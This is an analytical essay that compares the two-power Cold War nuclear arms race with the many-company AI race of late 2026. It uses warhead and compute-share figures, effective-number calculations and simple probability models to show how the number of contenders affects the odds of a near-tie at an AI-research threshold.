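# Two-power races and many-player races: how the number of contenders shapes AI development

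## The Cold War race between two powers, and what counts as a contender

The Cold War nuclear arms race was mainly a competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, and lasted from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. Each side built warheads, and the bombers, missiles and submarines to carry them, largely in response to what the other had or might soon have. Politicians, journalists and researchers now often describe AI development in similar terms, usually as a race between the United States and China. But AI development has more than two competitors. Several companies in each leading country develop advanced systems, some groups publish their models for anyone to run, and smaller countries fund their own programmes. It is hard to say how much this difference matters, because the number of competitors can affect a race in several ways, and these effects may oppose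 each other.

The comparison has many critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while a warhead is only a weapon. Many of them call it a "technology race" instead. Critics also point to the large part that non-state actors play in AI research, and to the difficulty of detecting a digital technology from outside. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, since we also learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The number of competitors is one of the differences worth examining for such lessons.

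### Contenders, thresholds and leads

A *contender* is a state or organisation that could reach a decisive technical goal first, or close behind the first, with resources it controls. This excludes allies and customers who would receive the technology from someone else, and laboratories that another body funds and directs. Judgments about who is a contender can be badly wrong. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany never came close to building one. A contest with two main powers is *bipolar*, and a contest with more than two is *multipolar*.

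For AI, the decisive goal is *the threshold*, the point at which AI systems can do most AI research themselves. The argument for choosing this point is that progress might then depend much less on the number of human researchers, so a small lead could grow quickly, though this is disputed. The nuclear equivalent was a first test explosion, which happened on a particular day and which other governments could often detect. A company could cross the AI threshold gradually and in private, and outsiders might argue for months about whether it had.

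A *lead* is the time between the first contender reaching the threshold and the second reaching it. Time is the right unit because a country can be years ahead in stockpiles but only months ahead in knowledge. In a *near-tie*, the second contender arrives within a few months of the first. The exact cutoff is a choice, and an estimate of the odds of a near-tie means little unless it gives the number of months.

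Much of the theory of races also relies on the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In an example with invented scores, two powers each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both build, each scores 1. If only one builds, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Each power therefore does better by building, whether it expects its rival to hold back (4 against 3) or to build (1 against 0). So both build and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. This outcome is the Nash equilibrium because a power that stopped building alone would score 0.

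The result depends on the scores. If mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side instead of 3, a power whose rival holds back does best to hold back as well, scoring 5 instead of 4. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both build, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Much disagreement about arms races is about which of these two games the rivals are playing. With three or more players, an equilibrium requires each player's choice to be its best reply to the choices of all the others. An equilibrium rules out gains only from a change by one player alone. Two players who change course together may both gain, and a treaty is one way for them to do so.

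### Five states with the bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and can be far more powerful. Five states tested both kinds during the Cold War. The later dates in this table come from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group; OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office; and Atomic Archive, a historical website.

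| State | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4.6 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 |

By these dates, the United States led the Soviet Union by a little over four years in fission and about three years in fusion. The shortest gap in the table is the 14 months between China's hydrogen bomb and France's.

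Some of the thermonuclear dates, however, depend on which test is counted. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and some lists count it as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Atomic Archive reserves the phrase "true fusion" for the 1955 device, which yielded 1.6 megatons. The British test of May 1957 yielded 200 to 300 kilotons, less than its makers expected. For China, some lists use a test of December 1966. The Soviet case matters most, because the earlier date cuts the American lead from three years to nine months. The length of a lead depends on the threshold chosen, and the threshold for AI is much vaguer than a test explosion.

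The two superpowers watched each other closely from the beginning. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Tennessee, on 10 March 1950 President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American warheads, to make an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. Four days later the Soviet government ordered its scientists to report progress on theirs. That left little time for a considered response, and the Soviet bomb was already under development, so the dates look more like evidence that each country worked on its bomb expecting the other to do the same than proof that one order caused the other. Espionage also kept the race close. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spying defeated the security of the wartime Manhattan Project, and that AI laboratories with equally strict security would leak their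 key ideas at a similar rate.

### Why it was still a race of two

The Cold War looks like a two-power race when judged by the size of arsenals, though the test dates alone could suggest a race of five, in which Britain reached the hydrogen bomb only 18 months after the Soviet Union. The figures below for 1950 to 1986 come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP. Those for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. The shares and the last column are calculated from these figures.

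| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | All others | Share of the two | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 30 | 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 347 | 99.1% | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 1,080 | 98.5% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 1,725 | 86% | 2.7 |

The *effective number of contenders* is one divided by the sum of the contenders' squared shares of the total. Two equal powers give 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If one of the two holds nine tenths of the total, the result falls to about 1.2. The measure is designed so that small players add very little to it. Nine states hold nuclear weapons in 2026, for example, but their effective number is 2.7.

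By warhead count, the contest was uneven for most of its first three decades. In 1960 the United States held more than twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet total did not pass the American one until 1978. The race was bipolar because no other country had nearly as many warheads. At the 1986 peak, China had the third-largest arsenal, with an estimated 425 warheads, and the American arsenal was 57 times as large. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that more than 125,000 warheads have been built since 1945, 53 per cent of them by the United States, 44 per cent by the Soviet Union and Russia, and 3 per cent by the other seven nuclear states together.

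These are outside estimates of secret arsenals, and the analysts have revised them. The older table gives Britain at most 350 warheads in the 1970s, but Kristensen and Norris later raised the British peak to about 500. The same table halves China's arsenal between 2005 and 2006 because of new information, so its earlier Chinese figures are probably too high. It also omits Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. These problems don't change the main result, since adding 500 warheads to the smaller states in 1986 lowers the superpowers' share by less than one percentage point. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, gives the same total of 12,187 warheads for 2026, but it is not an independent check because the Federation's analysts contribute to SIPRI's yearbook.

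A warhead matters little in this contest unless its owner can deliver it to the rival's homeland. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists the long-range forces of both sides year by year. It includes American strategic bombers from 1945, though the earliest needed overseas bases to reach Soviet targets, and Soviet bombers from 1956. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but the United States was first to put one on alert, an Atlas D in California on 31 October 1959. Soviet missiles of this range enter the list in 1960. Soviet submarines with ballistic missiles enter it in 1958, and the first American one, the *George Washington*, sailed with Polaris missiles on 15 November 1960. By the end of that year both superpowers had long-range bombers, intercontinental missiles and submarines with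 ballistic missiles.

No other country had anything similar for years afterwards. Britain sent its first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1968, with missiles bought from the United States. France followed with its own missile submarine in 1972, and China fielded a missile that could cross the Pacific in the early 1980s. The Chinese force stayed small for decades. Kristensen and Norris report that in 2013 American intelligence still credited it with only about 50 warheads on long-range missiles.

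### Where the smaller nuclear states mattered

The later nuclear states changed the central balance little because each superpower built mainly against the other. Planners in Washington and Moscow had to estimate how many of their own weapons would survive a surprise attack, and whether those weapons could do unacceptable damage in return. These estimates involved thousands of warheads on each side. During the Cold War, according to Norris and Cochran, the United States kept about two thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert, and the Soviet Union kept more than 80 per cent of its intercontinental missiles ready to fire within minutes. A few hundred British or French warheads, aimed at a Soviet Union that already faced the American arsenal, barely changed the estimates.

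China was a different case because by the mid-1960s it was on bad terms with both superpowers, so its weapons could not simply be added to either side. In 1967 it had about 25 warheads and had just tested a hydrogen bomb. That September the American government announced a limited missile defence, which it justified mainly by the threat of future Chinese missiles, but which Soviet planners also had to take into account. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border, and Moscow had a second nuclear adversary to plan for. Because both superpowers responded to China, it altered the race between them despite having only a tiny fraction of the world's warheads.

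Smaller powers could also matter by refusing to join an agreement. A Scientific American chronology of nuclear testing records that France and China declined to sign the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric tests. China had not yet tested a weapon, so all of the more than 20 atmospheric tests that the United Nations attributes to it came after the treaty. The two superpowers had each carried out more than 200, so France and China added a modest amount to the fallout, but they showed that an agreement between the largest powers does not bind the rest.

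Britain and France could in principle start a nuclear war, or turn a conventional one nuclear, without permission from Washington. France insisted on this freedom strongly enough to leave NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Kristensen and Norris judged in 2013 that even the small nuclear states, with the possible exception of North Korea, all had enough weapons to cause catastrophic damage in their regions and beyond. Two states set the pace of the Cold War arms race, but at least five could have begun a nuclear catastrophe by the end of 1964.

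### Counting states and counting organisations

Counting organisations instead of countries would have given many more than two contenders, even within the superpowers. The American Army, Navy and Air Force competed for money and missions. In late 1962 the Air Force alone had three versions of the Atlas missile in service, together with the Titan I and the first Minutemen, while the Navy was sending Polaris to sea. Soviet design bureaus competed in much the same way, and in the 1970s the government bought from two rivals at once, deploying 150 SS-17 missiles from one bureau and 360 SS-19s from another. Norris and Cochran attribute some of the differences between American agencies' estimates of Soviet forces to inter-agency politics. These rivalries probably produced more types of weapon, and perhaps more weapons, than a single organisation would have wanted.

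Nevertheless, one government made the decisions on each side. In 1985 the White House retired a submarine to stay within a treaty limit on missiles. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would take its 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and the Air Force had finished standing them down by the following day. The Navy's remaining Poseidon submarines came off alert under the same announcement. No service, laboratory or contractor could have kept its weapons on alert on the grounds that it disagreed with the president or that a competitor inside the country had not yet stood down. For this reason the many organisations inside the United States count as one contender.

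The same test applies to AI companies, but the answer is less clear. A company that can start a large training run, release a model or publish its parameters without asking anyone is a contender. If its government took over those decisions, as the American and Soviet governments did with the bomb, the company and its domestic rivals would become more like the Air Force and the Navy, which were parts of a single contender. Governments can also take partial control through licences, contracts or emergency powers, and might do so abruptly in a crisis. The number of contenders in a country can therefore change without any company opening or closing.

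The right unit to count also depends on the question. Two companies in the same city can reach the threshold within weeks of each other, which a count of states would miss. For a treaty, governments are the natural unit, provided that each can make its own companies comply. The number of contenders could matter in four ways. More contenders may make it more likely that two of them reach the threshold at almost the same time. More rivals may also change how much safety each one gives up for speed, and how fast all of them go. Each additional contender is one more actor that might be reckless enough to decide the outcome for everyone. It is also one more party whose consent an agreement may need and whose compliance the others have to check.

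## How many contenders there are in AI at the end of 2026

By a strict count, the United States has five AI contenders, China has perhaps four to six, and the rest of the world has almost none. Computing power, the stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run their models, is the easiest to count of the resources a contender must control. Companies disclose little about their chips, so most public figures on who has them are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures each stock in *H100 equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total rated performance.

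### The American developers

Five American developers have very large computing resources and work on the most advanced models. They mostly sell access to their best models without publishing the parameters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

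| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

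These estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that power into chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives almost the same number, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity for its own investors. OpenAI's estimate was that Anthropic had about three quarters of its power capacity, but reported cloud spending for 2025 suggests only 42 per cent. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to judge how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI laboratory rather than to advertising systems or outside customers.

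Little time separates these companies' leading models. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then. The median model led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead after GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The median is per model, so it may include cases in which a company overtook its own model. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

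Public rankings depend on when companies release their models, which can be months after they train them. A company may also hold a model back. The same week Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead, OpenAI restricted its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. The seven-week figure is therefore good evidence that several companies can quickly match each other's released models, but weaker evidence about the gap between their unreleased ones.

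Meta and SpaceXAI are less certain contenders than the other three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the companies with the most computing power do not necessarily have the best models, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has a capacity of about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using a few months before. It still has the larger Colossus 2, which it plans to expand. Microsoft and Amazon might also belong on the list, since both own huge numbers of chips and train large models of their own, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates their laboratories as much less advanced than those of Google and Meta.

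OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, and one of Anthropic's main suppliers is Google, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the five largest American owners together more than 70 per cent. Long contracts probably give OpenAI and Anthropic enough control to count as contenders. But a supplier could refuse to renew, which makes the five contenders less independent of each other than the American and Soviet weapons programmes were.

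### The Chinese developers

The gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the measure used. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, found that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public estimates, gives the scores behind that percentage as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one.

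The percentage difference between two ratings means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The gap in voters' preferences is therefore small, but the gap in ability could still be large for difficult research or programming, which most voters do not test.

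The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American lead is around 6.5 months, according to Heffernan. It used the Epoch index to estimate that a sixteenfold American advantage in training computation would produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers recover roughly half of this by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 6.5-month figure therefore seems to depend on a model of how computation turns into capability and on an uncertain allowance for distillation. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the most recent American models. That assessment does not establish the gap in general ability. Half a year is a reasonable central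 guess, and it is several times longer than the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index.

Chinese developers could build much less if they had only Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which it ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

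The rest comes from abroad by several routes, including legal purchases of weaker Nvidia chips and smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be close to OpenAI's whole capacity at the end of 2025. The two estimates use different units and probably cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. Both are uncertain because smugglers hide what they do.

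Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power as of November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Nearly all the foreign capacity Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

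On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates from a model that each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay Chinese developers by a little over a month by the end of 2028. It is unclear how well the rule will be enforced, and companies might stretch its exemption for chips that only run commercial recommendation systems.

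A Chinese laboratory that trains its best models on rented or smuggled American chips may not count as a contender, because it does not fully control its resources and Washington could take some of them away. Still, Chinese companies have stayed within about half a year of the leaders for some time despite export controls. They have done so with much less money. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. It seems right to be quite confident that China is one contender, and much less confident that its individual companies are.

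### Open models and national programmes

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so the open-weight developers largely overlap with the group above. Heffernan lists models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the high-ranking models of late 2026, and says low prices and open weights have made Chinese models popular even where they score somewhat lower. In November Baidu published the weights of another low-cost model.

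Mistral, in France, is the main open-weight developer outside China and the United States. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls it really the only European AI company and reports that its most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026. That rank may overstate how far behind Mistral is, because leaderboards list models, and a few developers with many versions each can fill most of the places above it. Still, it would be hard to argue from this rank that Mistral could reach the threshold close behind the leaders.

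MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, uses Epoch's data to give a rough count of notable language models from 2024 and 2025 by place of origin. The United States produced 104, China 62, South Korea 9, Britain 2 and the rest of Europe 6. The Stanford index's list is narrower, with 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, but the ratio between the two countries is almost the same.

Publishing a model adds users much faster than it adds contenders. A university or small company that downloads a strong open model gets the result of a training run it could never have paid for, and the publisher cannot take the model back. But to reach the threshold before OpenAI or Google, it would need large numbers of chips for its own experiments. If a few researchers found a much cheaper method, they might become contenders without many chips, and a count based on chips would miss them.

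National programmes outside the two leading countries face the same shortage. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) lists the European Union, Japan, Canada, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Singapore as investing in their own AI. The two Gulf states plan to spend more than £100 billion but still need American chips, and access to those chips became a key part of their talks with President Trump. Britain ranked third in the world by spending from 2013 to 2024, with $28 billion, behind American companies with $471 billion and Chinese companies with $119 billion.

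Most of these governments do not expect to become independent. They want enough capacity of their own to bargain with Washington and Beijing and to avoid being cut off suddenly. That worry has some basis, since in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. They are more dependent on other countries than the smaller nuclear states were. France could build and test its own hydrogen bomb, while a French or Emirati AI laboratory depends on chips that the United States can withhold. By the strict test, none of the national programmes is a contender at the end of 2026.

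### The effective number, worked out

The squared shares of the five American developers add up to 0.222, so the effective number of contenders is 1/0.222, or about 4.5. The result is close to five because no company has much more than a quarter of the total. It changes little under different estimates. It is still 3.6 if DeepMind is at the top of its range and the other four are at the bottom of theirs.

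This figure leaves out China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data so far cover only American developers because its researchers know the American industry better, though leading Chinese laboratories would in principle be included. As a rough correction, if 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents were about a third of China's computing power, the total was about 2 million. If half of that were divided equally among six Chinese developers, which is an invented split, each would have about 167,000, and the effective number for all eleven companies would be 6.0.

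Counting by country gives a very different result. Epoch's customs data show that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. If the remaining 18 per cent is spread thinly over many countries, it adds almost nothing to the sum of squared shares, and the effective number of contenders is 1/(0.72² + 0.10²), or 1.9. This is probably too high, because some of the chips in other countries belong to American cloud companies or serve Chinese tenants. If only the United States and China are counted, their shares are 88 and 12 per cent and the effective number is 1.3.

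| What the shares measure | Period | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by five American developers | December 2025 | 4.5 |
| The same, with six Chinese developers added (invented split) | December 2025 | 6.0 |
| Notable language models, by place of origin | 2024–25 | 2.3 |
| Computing power by country, all countries | since 2022 | 1.9 |
| Computing power by country, United States and China only | since 2022 | 1.3 |

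The contest between the United States and China is about as lopsided in computing power as the nuclear one was in the early 1960s, when the effective number of contenders by warheads was 1.2 to 1.4. The gap is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The two countries are much closer in models than in chips, since Chinese developers can learn from what the leaders release, so a measure based on chips understates how close China is today. But it may be a better guide to how close China will be at the threshold, if computing power then replaces human researchers as the main limit on progress.

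The number of companies may fall as well. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the world total. In its illustration, two companies that together start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster each year than the world total would have about 80 per cent within five years. If the other three American developers only kept pace with the world total, the effective number among the five would drop from 4.5 to 2.9. Epoch does not offer the illustration as a forecast, and notes that chip production might not expand fast enough to allow it.

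### One race between two powers, or two races

Many analysts treat AI as a contest between two states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a series of game models in which the only players are the United States and China. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country chooses once. It has the same structure as the first example of two powers deciding whether to build a weapon. Both countries would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

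Root then adds decisive new weapons that AI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the contest worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since the prospect of meeting again makes cooperation easier in many such games. The last version includes risks that grow over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. In this version, the two countries may find it worthwhile to cooperate to keep the technology from spreading to other actors, who are not players in the game.

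The data on chips and money support a two-player model fairly well. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's database to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train the most advanced models. Government controls also support the model, because a government that can restrict its rival's access to AI is clearly a player. The November rule on rented chips shows that Washington can reach into data centres in Malaysia to slow China, and Al Majalla reports that Chinese officials considered restricting foreign access to some of their country's advanced AI.

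The model fits less well when it treats each country as a single decision-maker. Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one between the United States and China and the other among a small group of companies, which he puts at about five but possibly as few as two or as many as twelve. That range is realistic, since two would fit a future in which OpenAI and Anthropic pull away from the rest, and twelve is close to the combined number of American and Chinese developers. He also emphasises how little the American government directs its companies. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and an order that President Trump signed on 2 June only invites some developers to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

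The pace of the competition also supports Ferguson. Companies take the lead from each other every few weeks, while the gap between the countries is closer to half a year. Companies also do things that a national programme would be unlikely to do, such as when SpaceXAI rented a data centre to a competitor. The two-race reading seems to describe late 2026 better, although the race between states strongly influences the race between companies through the supply of chips.

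Ferguson goes further and argues that less rivalry between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly. This is partly right, because the companies' political allies use the fear of losing to China as an argument against regulation. But American developers compete most often with each other, for the same customers and investors, and they would probably compete almost as hard if the Chinese laboratories stopped work.

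## How the number of contenders changes the odds of a near-tie

A contest with many contenders usually has a closer finish than a contest with two, mainly because each extra contender is another chance for someone to be just behind the leader. The five American developers and their Chinese rivals should therefore be more prone to a near-tie than the United States and the Soviet Union were. But the effect is small under some plausible assumptions about how much the contenders differ and how much they learn from each other.

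### Why a larger field usually leaves a smaller gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that each contender's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum M, and that the contender with the highest number wins. With two contenders, the numbers divide the line from 0 to M into three pieces: below the lower number, between the two, and above the higher one. Each piece has an average length of M/3. With n contenders there are n + 1 pieces, so the average gap between the winner and the runner-up is M/(n + 1).

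The pieces have equal means because of a symmetry. If n + 1 points are placed at random on a circle and the circle is cut open at one of them, it becomes a line with n random points on it. The pieces of the line are the arcs of the circle, and nothing distinguishes one arc from another, so they all have the same mean length.

If M is 100, the mean gap is 33 with two contenders, 17 with five and 9 with ten. Individual gaps vary a lot around these means. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the gap implies that the chance of a gap smaller than d is 1 − (1 − d/M)ⁿ. The chance of a gap below 10 is 19 per cent with two contenders, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

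Real contenders probably cluster around a middle level, with few far above or below it, so a bell curve (the normal distribution) may be more realistic. On a bell curve, the mean gap between the best and second-best contenders is 1.13 standard deviations with two contenders, 0.85 with three and 0.67 with five. Adding the third contender reduces the mean gap by a quarter, while going from five contenders to ten reduces it by only a fifth.

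This pattern does not always hold. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studies the same gap, because in its models a firm's profit margin depends on how far a customer's favourite product beats the next best. The result depends on the *tail* of the distribution, meaning how common extreme values are. When values have a hard upper limit, as in the even spread from 0 to M, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a bell curve, it shrinks so slowly that going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves it. For the exponential distribution, in which high values are somewhat more common, it does not shrink at all. When extreme values are more common still, as with large incomes, the gap grows as firms join.

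The table gives the mean gap between the best and second-best contenders in each case, calculated from standard formulas. The Pareto distribution is often used to describe large incomes.

| How capability varies | 2 contenders | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, from 0 to 100 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
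| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.03 | 2.84 |

The bell curve probably best fits companies that buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and improve their models step by step. The Pareto row would fit a field where progress depends on rare discoveries that put one company far ahead. Extra contenders would then mainly raise the chance that someone makes such a discovery, and the winner's lead would tend to be larger. Nobody knows which describes the final approach to the threshold.

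### From capability to arrival times

A near-tie is a matter of months, so it is simpler to model arrival times directly. Suppose that each contender reaches the threshold at random, at a constant rate, after an average wait of 36 months. Its chance of arriving in any given month is then about 1 in 36, however long it has already been trying. When the first contender arrives, the other n − 1 are each still waiting at the same rate, so together they arrive at a rate of (n − 1)/36 per month. The chance that none of them arrives in the next three months is exp(−(n − 1) × 3/36), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of a near-tie, with a cutoff of three months, is therefore

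1 − exp(−(n − 1) × 3/36).

This gives an 8 per cent chance of a near-tie with two contenders, 28 per cent with five and 53 per cent with ten. The mean gap is 36/(n − 1) months, which falls from three years with two contenders to nine months with five and four months with ten. For a given number of contenders, the odds depend only on the ratio of the cutoff to the average wait. With five contenders, either halving the average wait to 18 months or doubling the cutoff to six months would raise the chance of a near-tie to 49 per cent.

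| Assumptions | 2 contenders | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 36-month average wait, 3-month cutoff | 8% | 15% | 28% | 53% |
| The same, 6-month cutoff | 15% | 28% | 49% | 78% |
| Constant rate, first arrival after 18 months on average for any number, 3-month cutoff | 8% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 12 months, 3-month cutoff | 14% | 20% | 27% | 33% |

The result depends heavily on the first row's assumption that every new contender brings its own chance of success. Under that assumption, the first arrival also comes sooner as contenders are added, after 18 months on average with two but less than four with ten. This is reasonable if new contenders bring new chips, money and researchers. If they only divide a fixed supply, as in the third row, the field moves no faster, and the chance of a near-tie never exceeds 15 per cent, however many contenders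 there are. AI is probably between these two cases, because new companies have attracted investment that might not otherwise have gone into AI, but they also compete for a limited output of chips.

A constant rate is also unrealistic because it implies that a company with years of progress behind it is no closer to the threshold than when it began. In the last row, each contender's arrival date instead follows a bell curve around a shared expected date, with a standard deviation of one year. The odds of a near-tie still rise with the number of contenders, but they start higher and rise much more slowly, reaching about a third with ten contenders. Most of the rise comes from the first few added contenders.

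### Unequal contenders

The calculations so far treat contenders as equals, and adding a weak one has much less effect. Suppose each contender's chance of finishing in any given month stays constant, and two contenders have an average wait of 36 months. Adding a third with an average wait of 360 months raises the chance of a near-tie from 8 per cent to 9 per cent, while adding an equal third would raise it to 15 per cent. Even the one-point rise occurs only because the model allows the weak contender to finish early by luck. A contender certain to need three more years than the others would not change the odds. A national programme with few chips of its own therefore hardly changes the odds of a near-tie.

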